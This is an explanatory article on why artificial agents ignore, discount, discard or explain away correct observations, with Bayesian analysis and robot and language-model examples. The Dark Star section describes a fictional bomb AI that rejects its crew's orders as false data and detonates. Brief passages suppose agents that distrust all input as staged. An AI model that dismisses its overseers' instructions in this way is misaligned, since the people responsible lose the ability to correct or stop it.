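# When artificial agents reject their inputs: causes, consequences and safeguards

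## What does it mean for an artificial agent to reject its inputs?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a car that brakes by itself or a language model that operates a computer. It rejects an input when it receives information relevant to what it is doing, but that information affects neither its picture of the world nor its actions. Rejection is often sensible, since sensors produce false readings and documents contain lies. It is a fault when the information is true, because the agent then acts on a mistake it could have corrected.

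Rejection concerns information that reaches the agent, but there is no settled vocabulary for it. "Sensor denial" has no agreed technical meaning, and "denial" usually refers to something an outsider does. *Denial*, an entry on attacks against spacecraft in the public catalogue of MITRE, a US research organisation, covers measures that temporarily cut off access to a system or its use. The IT Law Wiki quotes a US Army manual in which denial means controlling what an enemy receives over the electromagnetic spectrum, for instance by jamming. Weather forecasters run "data denial" experiments, in which they withhold a class of observations from a forecasting system to measure how much worse the forecast gets. In each of these uses, somebody keeps the information from arriving.

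### The agent loop

The standard description of an agent is a loop. The agent receives an observation, which is anything that reaches it from outside while it operates, such as a sensor reading, an image, the output of a software tool or a message from a person. It combines the observation with its belief state, its current estimate of the state of the world. A policy, the rule that turns beliefs into actions, then selects an action. The action changes the world, which leads to the next observation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for language-model agents in text-based simulations and stresses that receiving an observation is different from using it.

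Agents need a belief state because observations are incomplete. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on simulating the environments that agents work in, gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of the computer even though the command may print nothing informative. An agent that relied only on its latest observation would have no record that the file was gone.

In some robots the belief state is an explicit table. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, describe a robot that keeps a probability for every place where it might be. When a reading s arrives, the robot recalculates the entry for each location l:

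new belief in l = α × P(s | l) × old belief in l

Here P(s | l) is the probability of getting reading s at location l, and α is a scaling factor that makes the entries add up to one. The old belief, held before the observation, is the prior. A robot that senses a door beside it raises the probability of every place next to a door and lowers the rest.

A language-model agent usually has no such table. In the loop that *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes, the software around the model assembles a text from the instructions, the goal and a transcript of earlier steps. The model writes an action, the environment carries it out and returns an observation with a flag for success or failure, and the software adds both to the transcript. The belief state is only implicit, so researchers have to infer it from the model's answers, behaviour or internal activity. "Belief" here describes something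 researchers measure, and Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) caution in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that it is not a claim about human-like thought.

The running example is a delivery robot driving down an office corridor at 1 metre per second. Its map shows nothing between it and the end wall 10 metres ahead, but someone has left a crate on the floor. The robot's range sensor, which sends out a laser pulse and records the echo, measures a distance of 2 metres. The reading is correct and should make the robot brake.

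The cause of a reading is less clear from the robot's own data. *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model* (De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx, 2014) reviews models in which a range reading has one of four causes: an object on the map, an object missing from the map, a sensor failure that yields the maximum distance, or an unknown cause that yields a random value. A reading of 2 metres could come from the crate, from random error, or even from a wall on the map if the robot has lost track of its position. How much the robot should trust the reading depends on how likely each cause is.

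### Five forms of rejection

Neglect is the simplest way for the reading to go unused. The agent receives the reading but never judges it, and the reading has no influence on belief or action. The sensor's software might write each reading to a memory location that the steering program never opens, or a trained steering network might have learned to follow the floor markings alone. Wang and colleagues describe a language-model agent that went off to search for a knife when one was already in view on the target table. The repair is to connect the reading to the steering program, or to retrain the network to use it.

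With discounting, the reading does enter the estimate, but at a weight too small to matter. Suppose the robot moves its estimate of the nearest obstacle's position one hundredth of the way towards each new measurement. The first reading shifts the estimate from 10 metres to 9.92. At ten readings a second, the robot takes twenty readings before it hits the crate, and by then it still places the nearest obstacle about 8.5 metres from where it started. An engineer could cause this by choosing the weight for a much noisier sensor, and could fix it by changing that weight.

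To discard an observation, an agent needs a rule that marks it as invalid and removes it before it can change the belief state. Many estimators use a gate, a limit on how far a reading can differ from the prediction before it is treated as an error. With a gate of 3 metres, a reading that falls 8 metres short of the prediction never enters the estimate, however often it recurs. Fox and colleagues built such a rule for a museum guide robot. It deleted readings that were, with a probability above 0.99, shorter than the map predicted, because visitors crowding round the robot cause short readings. The rule was meant to help locate the robot, and for that purpose the visitors were noise. In the part of a robot that looks for obstacles, the same rule would delete readings of people in its path. An engineer can widen the gate, or add a second rule that reopens it after several consecutive surprising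 readings agree with one another.

An agent that explains away a reading keeps it but changes what it takes the reading to be evidence for. The robot registers 2 metres but attributes this to sunlight on the lens, a miscalibrated sensor or an obstacle its operators simulated for a drill, so its beliefs about the corridor stay the same. Adjusting a threshold does not fix this, so the agent has to test its explanation, for example by consulting a second sensor or slowing down to see whether the distance shrinks as it advances.

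In the extreme case, an agent rejects all its inputs, and no possible observation would change what it does. A robot that executes a timed list of wheel commands is an example. It runs open loop, meaning that it acts on a plan without correction from observations, and the fix is to let observations change the plan. An agent can also be blind to only a particular kind of event. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) analyses rare and costly events that people perceive as impossible although they do occur. Someone with that blind spot may respond well to everything else.

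All five robots hit the crate at the same speed, and a bystander could not tell them apart. A more accurate sensor would not have prevented any of the collisions, because the reading was already correct.

Psychologists have drawn similar distinctions for people. In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) proposed seven responses to data that contradict a person's theory: ignore the data, reject them, exclude them from the theory's scope, hold them in abeyance, reinterpret them, make peripheral changes to the theory, or change the theory itself. In a fuller treatment, *The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) counted the first six as ways of protecting the existing theory. Ignoring resembles neglect, rejection resembles discarding, and reinterpretation is close to explaining away. One of their examples of reinterpretation is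 a six-year-old, studied by Jean Piaget, who expected a balance with equal weights to tip like a seesaw. When it stayed level, the child said this was because both weights were light.

None of the five forms corresponds to abeyance, which the corridor robot could use. It would accept the reading as valid, treat it as unexplained for now, and slow down in the meantime. Chinn and Brewer also remarked that the artificial-intelligence programs of their day, built for scientific discovery, mostly took conflicting data as correct and revised the theory. To question its data, a machine needs rules for doing so or training that has the same effect.

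### The swap test

The swap test checks whether an observation affected an agent's action by changing the observation, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the action changes. For the corridor robot, an engineer replays the recorded run through the control software twice, once with a reading of 2 metres and once with 10. If the wheel commands are identical, the reading did not influence them. A language model's output is partly random, so a tester has to run each version repeatedly and compare how often each action appears.

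Removing an observation is a cruder form of rejection. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports a small trial of hiding an error message that a software agent had already received. When the message stayed visible, the error did not recur in any of nine cases. When it was hidden, the agent issued another command and hit the same error in all nine. The message clearly helped the agent avoid repeating the error, but nine cases with one kind of feedback are little evidence about other kinds.

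Okcu and colleagues swapped the reasoning instead of the observation. They placed gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, in a grid drawn in text, with walls, a key and a locked door. In 396 trials, they combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The transplanted reasoning influenced the model's choice more than the grid did. On average, the model gave the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they transplanted, and gave the move it had originally chosen for that grid a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

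When a swap test finds no influence, it doesn't identify the cause, because all five forms produce the same unchanged action. The problem may not even be in the model's beliefs, since an observation can affect what the model reports without changing what it does. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues use as illustrations, the model correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked, but still walked into the wall.

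To separate such failures, Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and inferred from its choices which positions it favoured. They split the expected loss from each move into two parts. The first, the belief-action gap, is the loss from not taking the best move under the model's own belief. The second, the value of perfect information, is the further gain that knowing the true state would bring. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, while the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning brought the moves closer to what the decoded beliefs recommended, even as those beliefs became vaguer. The estimates are indirect, and the researchers say that these measures do not by themselves identify the cause of any one failure.

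The value of information also explains why an agent is sometimes right to leave its action unchanged. Information has value for a decision only if it could change the best choice. If the robot is about to turn into an office 1 metre ahead, a crate 2 metres ahead is irrelevant, and the robot makes no mistake by driving on. It may even have added the crate to its map, which would not show in its actions. A tester therefore has to judge, independently of the test, which observation ought to change the action.

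Whether an agent responds to a changed input can also depend on the size of the change. A robot with a 3-metre gate, which rejects readings more than 3 metres from what it expects, may adjust its speed when the reading moves from 10 metres to 8 but do nothing when it moves from 10 to 2. A tester who tried only small changes would miss the rejection.

### Broken sensors, jamming and forgery

An agent can wrongly reject a correct observation only if it receives one. When a sensor is broken, the failure happens earlier, because the correct observation never reaches the agent. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes outright damage as relatively easy to detect and subtle degradation as much harder. Attackers can also trick a sensor into registering things that aren't there or failing to register things that are.

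Jamming would leave the corridor robot with no usable reading, while forgery would give it a false one. MITRE's *Sensor Data* describes fabricated measurements that estimation and control software treats as true, and warns that even a small, consistent bias can drive an estimator to a wrong state. The remedy for forgery is to make the agent more suspicious of its readings, but this also makes it disbelieve true ones. An agent that alters its own inputs is a separate case, because it corrupts the observation at the source and may then believe the result completely.

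### Hidden rejection

Rejection is hidden when neither the agent's output nor its logs show that the observation went unused. Logs commonly record that an observation arrived, but not whether the agent used it. The corridor robot's log may contain a time stamp, a range of 2 metres and then a command to continue, so an investigator could easily conclude that the robot had considered the obstacle and judged it harmless. Transcripts of language-model agents have the same weakness. The loop in *Feedback That Backfires* adds every observation to the transcript word for word, whether or not the model uses it. Asking the agent is also unreliable, because the model in the grid could answer correctly about the wall and still walk into it.

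Discarding is probably the easiest form of rejection to detect, because the agent applies an explicit rule to each reading. Fox and colleagues, for example, could plot exactly which measurements each version of their software had used. Neglect is harder to detect because it involves no decision that could be logged.

### Wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance

An agent can err by disbelieving a true observation (wrongful rejection) or by believing a false one (wrongful acceptance). Making the agent more suspicious reduces wrongful acceptance but increases wrongful rejection.

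An agent can have good reason to reject an input. *High Precision In-Pipe Robot Localization with Reciprocal Sensor Fusion* (2020) describes a robot whose laser range finder often hits the pipe wall instead of the surface it is meant to measure. The false readings are always too short, become more likely as the robot drives deeper, and look very much like correct ones apart from the offset. The robot filters them out by comparing each reading with the distance its wheel sensors have recorded. Rejecting false readings also matters when a robot is avoiding obstacles. A delivery robot that braked for every short reading in a corridor would make few deliveries. *Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors* (2024) aims to reduce false detections because they can make a robot freeze.

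Fox and colleagues measured both errors on the same recording, 4.8 hours of a robot guiding visitors through a museum in Bonn. For long stretches, people corrupted more than half of the robot's readings. Software that used every reading had the robot's position wrong 26.8% of the time. A filter that kept only readings that confirmed the current position estimate cut this to 1.1%. The researchers then altered the data to simulate the robot being turned and shifted at random moments, without notifying the software. With the filter, the position was wrong 72.8% of the time, compared with 39.5% without it, because the filter discarded the readings that could have exposed the mistake.

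The rule that deleted only unexpectedly short readings did well on both tests, with 1.2% and 7.8%. It kept unexpectedly long readings, which can reveal that the position in a robot's belief state is wrong. The trade-off therefore holds when the threshold of a given rule changes, but a rule that uses knowledge of how false readings arise can reduce both errors at once.

Regulators have had to deal with the same two errors, missing a real obstacle and reacting to a false one. When the US Department of Transportation proposed a standard for automatic emergency braking in 2023, it included tests of whether a car brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its path, and tests for false activation. In one false-activation test, the car must not mistake a steel trench plate for an obstacle. Federal regulations (eCFR) describe this as a plate often used in road construction to cover unsafe pavement temporarily.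 The final standard dates from May 2024 and gives manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, but litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left it unclear whether and in what form it will take effect, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

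## When is it rational to disbelieve an observation?

An agent can wrongly reject a true observation while reasoning correctly. What matters is whether the observation was more likely to be false than true, given what the agent knew at the time. Bayes' rule, which the museum robot used to update its table of possible positions, gives a way to work this out. It compares explanations of the same reading. For two explanations A and B:

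P(A | reading) / P(B | reading) = P(A) / P(B) × P(reading | A) / P(reading | B)

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, or how much more probable A was than B before the reading arrived. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much better A predicts the reading than B does. An engineer can add "the sensor is wrong" to the list of explanations. Without that explanation, the agent would attribute every short reading to an obstacle, including false returns.

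Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an obstacle each time the corridor robot checks the stretch ahead. The sensor gives a short reading 99% of the time when there is an obstacle and 1% of the time when the corridor is clear. In a million checks, the robot meets 100 obstacles on average and detects 99 of them. It also gets 9,999 short readings from the 999,900 checks of a clear corridor. Only 99 of the 10,098 short readings come from real obstacles, so after a single short reading, the chance that there is an obstacle is just under 1%.

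The result is so low because false returns are much more common than obstacles. If false returns occurred once in 100,000 checks, the same reading would mean a 91% chance of an obstacle.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, treats such cases as a problem of dividing blame between a central hypothesis and the auxiliary assumptions that connect it to the data. For the robot, the central hypothesis h is that the corridor is clear, and the auxiliary assumption a is that the sensor is working. A short reading contradicts the two together. If it does nothing else, then:

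P(h | reading) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose an agent's prior probability that a corridor is clear, P(h), is 0.9999, and the probability that its sensor is working given that the corridor is clear, P(a | h), is 0.99. If the sensor then reports an obstacle, the probability that the corridor is clear falls only to 99%, and the agent attributes the report almost entirely to a sensor fault. Gershman stresses that this is ordinary rational inference and does not require wishful thinking.

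Keeping an established theory when observations seem to contradict it can still lead to error. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept Newton's theory of gravitation and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. A year later, observers found Neptune. Le Verrier explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist, and Newton's theory needed replacing.

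### Independent reports and shared faults

Short readings from several sensors can overcome the low prior. If the sensors' errors are independent, each short reading multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 99. Two short readings bring the probability of an obstacle to about 50%, and three to about 99%.

Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, made a similar calculation for reports of a resurrection. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes it in a book review quoted in the blog post *and one that, as John Earman has noted* (2011). Babbage supposed that a trillion people had died without coming back to life. Eleven independent witnesses, each truthful 99 times in 100, would still make it probable that the next person had come back to life, though by the robot's arithmetic seven witnesses would be enough.

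More readings from the same sensor may add no information. Suppose the false returns come from a smear on the lens, which shortens every reading until someone wipes it off. The first short reading raises the chance of an obstacle to about 1%, and the next thousand leave it there, because a smeared sensor would produce them in a clear corridor too. *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (2023), an economic model of how people process evidence, includes the general point that evidence carries no information if it would favor the same side whatever the truth is, so a Bayesian keeps the prior.

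The decision-makers in that model make their own evidence one-sided by discarding weak signals. If the signs for a belief are rare but strong and the signs against it are frequent but weak, they keep mostly favourable signs, whether or not the belief is true. An agent that drops its weakest readings could mislead itself in the same way, even if its sensor works well.

Several sensors with a shared fault are no better than one. Low sunlight, for example, might dazzle every laser scanner that faces the same way. If c is the probability of a fault that makes all the sensors report an obstacle, then however many of them agree:

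odds of an obstacle ≤ prior odds / c

If c, the chance of a shared fault, is 1 in 100, the chance of an obstacle never rises above 1%. If c is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 9%. The chance of an obstacle can pass 50% only if the shared fault is rarer than obstacles.

Too much agreement can count against a claim. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled police line-ups, using earlier experiments to estimate that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1 line-up in 100 is biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, and they suspect that a rate below 1% would be optimistic. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, it peaks below 95% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls with each additional witness who agrees. A fair line-up seldom produces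 a long run of agreement even when the suspect is guilty, so a long run suggests that the line-up is biased.

The corridor robot has a similar clue if the reading stays at exactly 2 metres while it advances, which points to a stuck sensor.

The same limit applies to computers. Cryptographic software checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four. Sixty-four repetitions should reduce the risk of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimated a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, within a month, a memory error will alter the program so that it passes every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. Error-correcting memory can reduce it, but further repetition cannot.

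The possibility of a fault weakens a single strong piece of evidence more than it weakens several modest pieces combined. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, compares one report that multiplies the odds by ten billion with ten independent reports that each multiply them by ten. If nothing can go wrong, the two are equally strong evidence. But if each report has, say, its own separate 1-in-1,000 chance of coming out positive regardless of the truth, the single report can multiply the odds by no more than 1,000, while the ten weaker ones together still multiply them by about nine billion. An engineer who needs to overcome a low prior may therefore do better with several mediocre sensors of different kinds than with one superb sensor.

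### When evidence points to deception

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this reasoning to human testimony in *Queer uses for probability theory*, chapter 5 of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). The section *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers* discusses an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954, in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, but she reportedly made 9,410. A forum summary of the argument, *miracles and why not to believe them*, gives the probability of getting that result by luck as 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹.

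If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, telepathy would be almost certain. Jaynes adds deception, which for him includes honest recording errors, hidden mirrors and outright fabrication. He assumes that deception would be about as likely to produce the reported score as telepathy would. The data then rule out luck but don't change the relative probability of deception and telepathy.

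Jaynes put his own prior for telepathy at about 1 in 10 billion. If deception has a prior of 1 in 1,000, a figure used only for illustration, the probability of telepathy rises to 1 in 10 million, while the probability of deception rises to near certainty.

Jaynes writes that sensational reports have the opposite of their intended effect. This is a slight overstatement, because on his own assumptions the report makes telepathy a little more probable. It would make telepathy less probable only if the report were much more likely under deception than under telepathy, in this example more than a thousand times more likely.

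More trials by the same experimenters would not help, since deception would affect all their results. According to Jaynes, advocates of telepathy have to bring the reader's total prior for deception below the prior for telepathy itself. He and G. L. Bretthorst had met similar disbelief from other researchers at first, when they found a way to estimate the frequencies in a signal with a resolution orders of magnitude better than the usual method gave. They gave away their programs so that doubters could try them on data of their own choosing, and the method won acceptance.

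Later evidence also supported the suspicion of deception in the Soal experiments. But the same reasoning can lead people to reject something true. When the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed meteorites as folklore because they were rare and stones falling from the sky seemed absurd. They changed their minds after scientists studied fragments from a fall at L'Aigle in 1803. Jaynes concluded that rational people can disbelieve someone who is telling the truth. The same problem occurs when language models label real news as fake.

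### Explanations that fit everything

An agent that believes it is being deceived can fit almost any observation into that belief. If a second sensor confirms that a crate is there, the agent can conclude that someone tampered with both sensors, and if a person shouts a warning, it can conclude that the person is part of the deception. *When Rituals Fail*, which applies Gershman's analysis to religious practice, describes similar reasoning about rainmaking. When no rain falls, believers can blame someone who broke a taboo and keep their faith in the ritual.

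Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, considers the hypothesis that he is a brain in a vat, to which scientists feed experiences by computer. In its broad form, the hypothesis specifies only that the scientists supply some experiences. Nearly any experiences would fit it, so the orderly ones that people have are extremely improbable under it. To illustrate how rare order is among the possibilities, Huemer had a computer fill a grid of a million pixels with random colours 200 times, and every image looked like static.

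Real scientists would not choose experiences at random. Huemer replies that they might want to produce pleasure, or a funny story, or the sensation of purple, and that few would have both the wish and the skill to simulate an ordinary life without visible faults. A narrower hypothesis can specify that they have both. Ordinary experience then has a high likelihood under the hypothesis, but the hypothesis has a low prior probability for the same reasons.

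The corridor robot can test a broad suspicion in this way. Suppose it takes ten readings on its way to the crate, and they shrink as they should. A deceiver who picked each reading at random from 100 possible distances would produce that sequence with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so even a robot that began 99% sure of this kind of deception should abandon the idea. However, a deceiver who wanted to imitate a crate would produce the sequence as reliably as a crate does. The readings are no evidence against that hypothesis, so whether the robot should believe them depends on how common such deceivers are.

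Huemer's argument does not help Mrs Stewart, because anyone who fakes a telepathy experiment wants a high score, which makes the narrow hypothesis quite plausible. The same is true of forged banknotes, which people make to look real. An agent that suspects a staged scene has to estimate how often people stage that particular scene, which may be far less often than they deceive in general.

In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that we should not entirely ignore radical doubts. He is about 99% confident that his life is roughly what it seems, and divides the remaining 1% among all the skeptical possibilities, including that he is dreaming or that he came into existence a few moments ago.

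### Why a prior should not be zero

Evidence can weaken an agent's strong belief that it is being deceived only if the agent gave the truth some probability to begin with. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Jaynes calls a prior of zero for extrasensory perception "too dogmatic", because no amount of evidence could then change the reasoner's mind.

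If the corridor robot's prior probability for an obstacle were zero, it would not believe one was there even if a thousand independent sensors detected it, whereas seven could be enough if the prior were 1 in a trillion.

The sensor model can also introduce a zero probability. If the model treats a certain reading as impossible at some location, one such reading permanently sets that location's probability to zero. The range-sensor models in the previous section avoid this by including an unknown cause that can produce any value at random.

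An agent that gives the truth a prior of zero can never reach it, but may still change its beliefs in response to evidence. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021) shows that such an agent's view stays fixed if there are only two alternatives, but can switch erratically between false ones if there are more. In one simulation, the decision-makers rule out the correct option and divide their belief equally between the other two. They soon settle on one of these, then switch as more information arrives. Such an agent might well appear responsive in a swap test.

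### Acting on a reading that is probably false

After one short reading, the robot should believe that the corridor is probably clear. Whether it should brake is a separate question, and the answer depends on the costs. If a collision costs 1,000 units and a stop costs 1, braking is worthwhile when:

probability of an obstacle × 1,000 > 1

The threshold is therefore 0.1%. Before the reading, the probability is 0.01%, and driving on has an expected loss of 0.1 units. The reading raises the probability to almost 1% and the expected loss to 9.8 units, so the robot should brake even though the reading is 99% likely to be false. If a gate deleted the reading as a probable error, the robot's belief about the corridor would still be reasonable, but it would drive on when it should brake.

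The same applies when an agent suspects deception. A robot that is 99% sure its operators have simulated the crate for a drill should still stop, because the 1% chance that the crate is real makes the expected loss from not stopping 10 units.

Braking at every short reading causes many false stops. If the robot checks the corridor ten times a second and false returns are independent, it will make a false stop about once every 10 seconds of driving, or every 10 metres. The table compares three rules over a million checks, using the probabilities above. The total penalty includes stops for real obstacles.

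| Rule | False stops | Collisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sensor | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Brake at the first short reading | 9,999 | 1 | 11,098 |
| Brake only if a second, independent reading is also short | 100 | 2 | about 2,190 |

Stopping for every false return is wasteful, but it does only about a ninth as much harm as ignoring the sensor. The objection succeeds if a collision is less than about 100 times as harmful as a stop, because one short reading then does not justify braking. It also succeeds at the original ratio if the sensor gives false returns more than about one time in ten. Stopping is much more harmful on a motorway, because another car may hit the stopping car from behind.

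The third rule has a lower expected loss because the robot takes a second reading before deciding. At 1 metre per second, it travels only 10 centimetres before that reading. If it can still stop in time, waiting has an expected loss of about 0.12 units, compared with 1 unit for braking at once. A long second reading returns the chance of an obstacle to 1 in 10,000, so the robot drives on, while a short one raises it to about 50%, so the robot brakes. If the robot is too close to the possible obstacle to wait, it should brake immediately.

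A second reading doesn't help if it has the same fault as the first. If a smear on the lens makes the robot's first distance reading too short, the second will be too short as well, and the robot will stop as often as it would with one reading. It then needs a different kind of sensor, or someone to clean the lens.

How an agent should respond to a suspected shared fault depends on which error is worse. Gunn and colleagues cite the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. In their model, unanimity suggests that the trial was flawed, which gives a court that fears executing an innocent person reason to acquit. For the corridor robot, a collision is the worse error, so it should stop and call for an inspection when its sensors agree suspiciously well that something is ahead.

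## Could an agent reject everything, and would it choose to?

An agent that distrusts one sensor can still learn from the others. Under total rejection it learns from nothing. If the museum robot rejected everything, it would in effect treat each reading as equally probable at every location, so no reading would change its table of positions. Its belief state would be the prior, carried forward by its own predictions:

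new belief in l = Σ P(l | l′, action) × old belief in l′

Here P(l | l′, action) is the probability that the action takes the robot from location l′ to location l, and Σ adds up the results for every possible l′. The formula has no term for a sensor reading, so every action is open loop. An engineer could work out all the robot's wheel commands before switching it on.

Rejecting every input does no harm in a short, predictable task. A toaster with a timer makes acceptable toast without sensing the bread, and the corridor robot could cover its next 10 centimetres without a sensor.

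### How errors grow without feedback

Small errors accumulate over longer tasks. Suppose wheel slip adds 0.01 square metres to the variance of the robot's position at every step, and the slips are independent. Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is its square root: 10 centimetres after one step, 1 metre after 100 steps and about 3 metres after 1,000. If the robot also had a position sensor with a typical error of 10 centimetres, and combined each reading with its prediction, weighting the two to minimise error, its typical error would settle at about 8 centimetres.

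A constant error grows faster than a random one. If a robot sets off down the middle of a 2-metre-wide corridor with its heading wrong by one degree, it drifts 1.7 centimetres sideways per metre and reaches the wall after about 57 metres.

In a system that is unstable without feedback, the error grows exponentially. A two-wheeled balancing robot is an example, since a slight lean makes it lean further. If the difference between its real and predicted lean grows by 10% a step, an initial error of 0.01 degrees exceeds 10 degrees after 73 steps. Measuring the initial lean ten times more accurately would delay this by only about 24 steps.

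An agent that rejects everything may still estimate its own uncertainty correctly. The delivery robot's belief could spread out until it gave every place in the building a similar probability. That belief would accurately reflect how lost the robot was, but the robot would have no way to find out where it was.

### Bomb 20

In John Carpenter and Dan O'Bannon's science-fiction comedy film *Dark Star* (1974), an intelligent bomb called Bomb 20 reasons its way to rejecting all its inputs. The bomb gets stuck in a spaceship's bomb bay with its countdown running, and Lieutenant Doolittle goes outside to reason with it. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days (2015) describes him as giving the bomb a crash course in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, in the hope of making it doubt its sensory data.

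In the dialogue quoted on IMDb, the bomb is sure it exists because it thinks. When Doolittle asks how it knows anything else exists, it replies, "My sensory apparatus reveals it to me." He persuades it that the order to detonate may not have been genuine, and it suspends the countdown to think. Later it dismisses the crew's new orders as false data, decides its only purpose is to explode, and detonates.

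Its reasoning amounts to the following argument:

1. The bomb knows that it exists, because it thinks.
2. It knows about everything else only through its sensors.
3. Its sensors could be wrong.
4. So it cannot be certain that anyone ordered it to detonate.
5. It should treat anything uncertain as false.
6. So it should ignore the crew's orders.
7. Its purpose is to explode.
8. So it should explode.

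Doolittle needs only the first four steps, which are reasonable. The fifth is a mistake, because an order that might be false may still be genuine. The bomb also applies this step selectively. If it ignores every uncertain order, it should also ignore the order to detonate, which was its reason for exploding now instead of later. It never questions the purpose its makers built into it.

As with braking, the decision should depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If the bomb gave any weight to the crew's lives, it should have waited even if it was 99% sure that their orders were false, because a short delay would do little harm. By rejecting all its inputs, it lost the information that could have stopped it but kept its built-in goal.

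### Does total distrust undermine itself?

Doolittle taught the bomb to distrust its senses, but it heard him through those same senses. If it should ignore everything its sensors deliver, it should ignore his lesson too. The same objection applies to any agent that distrusts all its inputs because of something it observed.

The objection applies only to total distrust. Suppose the corridor robot receives a message that all its incoming data are forged. If the message is true, it may be forged too, so the robot has no good reason to believe it. A message that only the laser is faulty doesn't have this problem, because the robot can distrust the laser and still trust the radio link that carried the message.

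The objection also applies only partly to Doolittle's argument. The bomb can confirm by reasoning that sensors might be wrong, much as a student can check a proof without trusting the teacher. However, reasoning alone shows only that error is possible. To conclude that its inputs are probably false, an agent needs an estimate of how often they are false, which has to come from observations or from its prior.

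The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), analyses a similar problem in cosmology. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a Boltzmann brain as matter that randomly assembles into a human brain for a moment, with false memories. In some models of the universe, random fluctuations eventually produce far more observers than ordinary evolution does. People who accept such a model should conclude that they are probably fluctuations. But then their apparent knowledge of physics is probably random too, so they have no reason to trust the model. Carroll, following the philosopher David Albert, calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that it could be true but nobody could believe it with good reason.

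More observations would not help. In a dialogue by Carroll, a scientist checks that radiation from the early universe is still there a second later, which would be extremely unlikely if it were a fluctuation. A colleague replies that, in such a universe, most observers who remember making that check would be fluctuations too. Carroll therefore recommends giving these models a prior of zero or very close to it. A prior slightly above zero would respect Cromwell's rule. Page (2017) agrees in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* that the models are unstable but argues that conventional Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them.

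Carroll's argument applies to an artificial agent only if its distrust rests on what it has observed. A designer can instead build a robot with a fixed assumption that all its sensors produce noise. The robot can then discard every observation without weakening that assumption, because no observation supported it. Its position is stable, even if it is wrong, but the assumption also prevents it from learning.

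Language models are an intermediate case because their priors come largely from text they were trained on before they began operating. A model that learned from this text that its inputs are often staged could distrust everything it meets in use without undermining its reasons for doing so. This matters for agents that mistake the real world for a simulation. But a model that also distrusts its training text, for instance because it believes all text is fabricated, would undermine those reasons.

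### Can free information make an agent worse off?

An agent that doubts its sensors can still read them and give the readings little weight. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers a Bayesian agent's expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of this idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

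The proof, which Schwarz sets out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, compares two quantities:

value of deciding first = max over a of [Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)]

value of looking first = Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)]

Here e is a possible observation, a is an action, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of that action given that observation. An agent that decides before looking has to choose one action for all possible observations, while an agent that looks first can choose the best action for each. The agent that looks first can still choose the action it would have chosen without looking, so the second quantity is at least as large as the first.

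Suppose that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a stop in the corridor robot example. Looking, and braking at every short reading, then cuts the expected loss per check from 0.1 units to about 0.011. If no reading could change the robot's action, looking would not change the expected loss.

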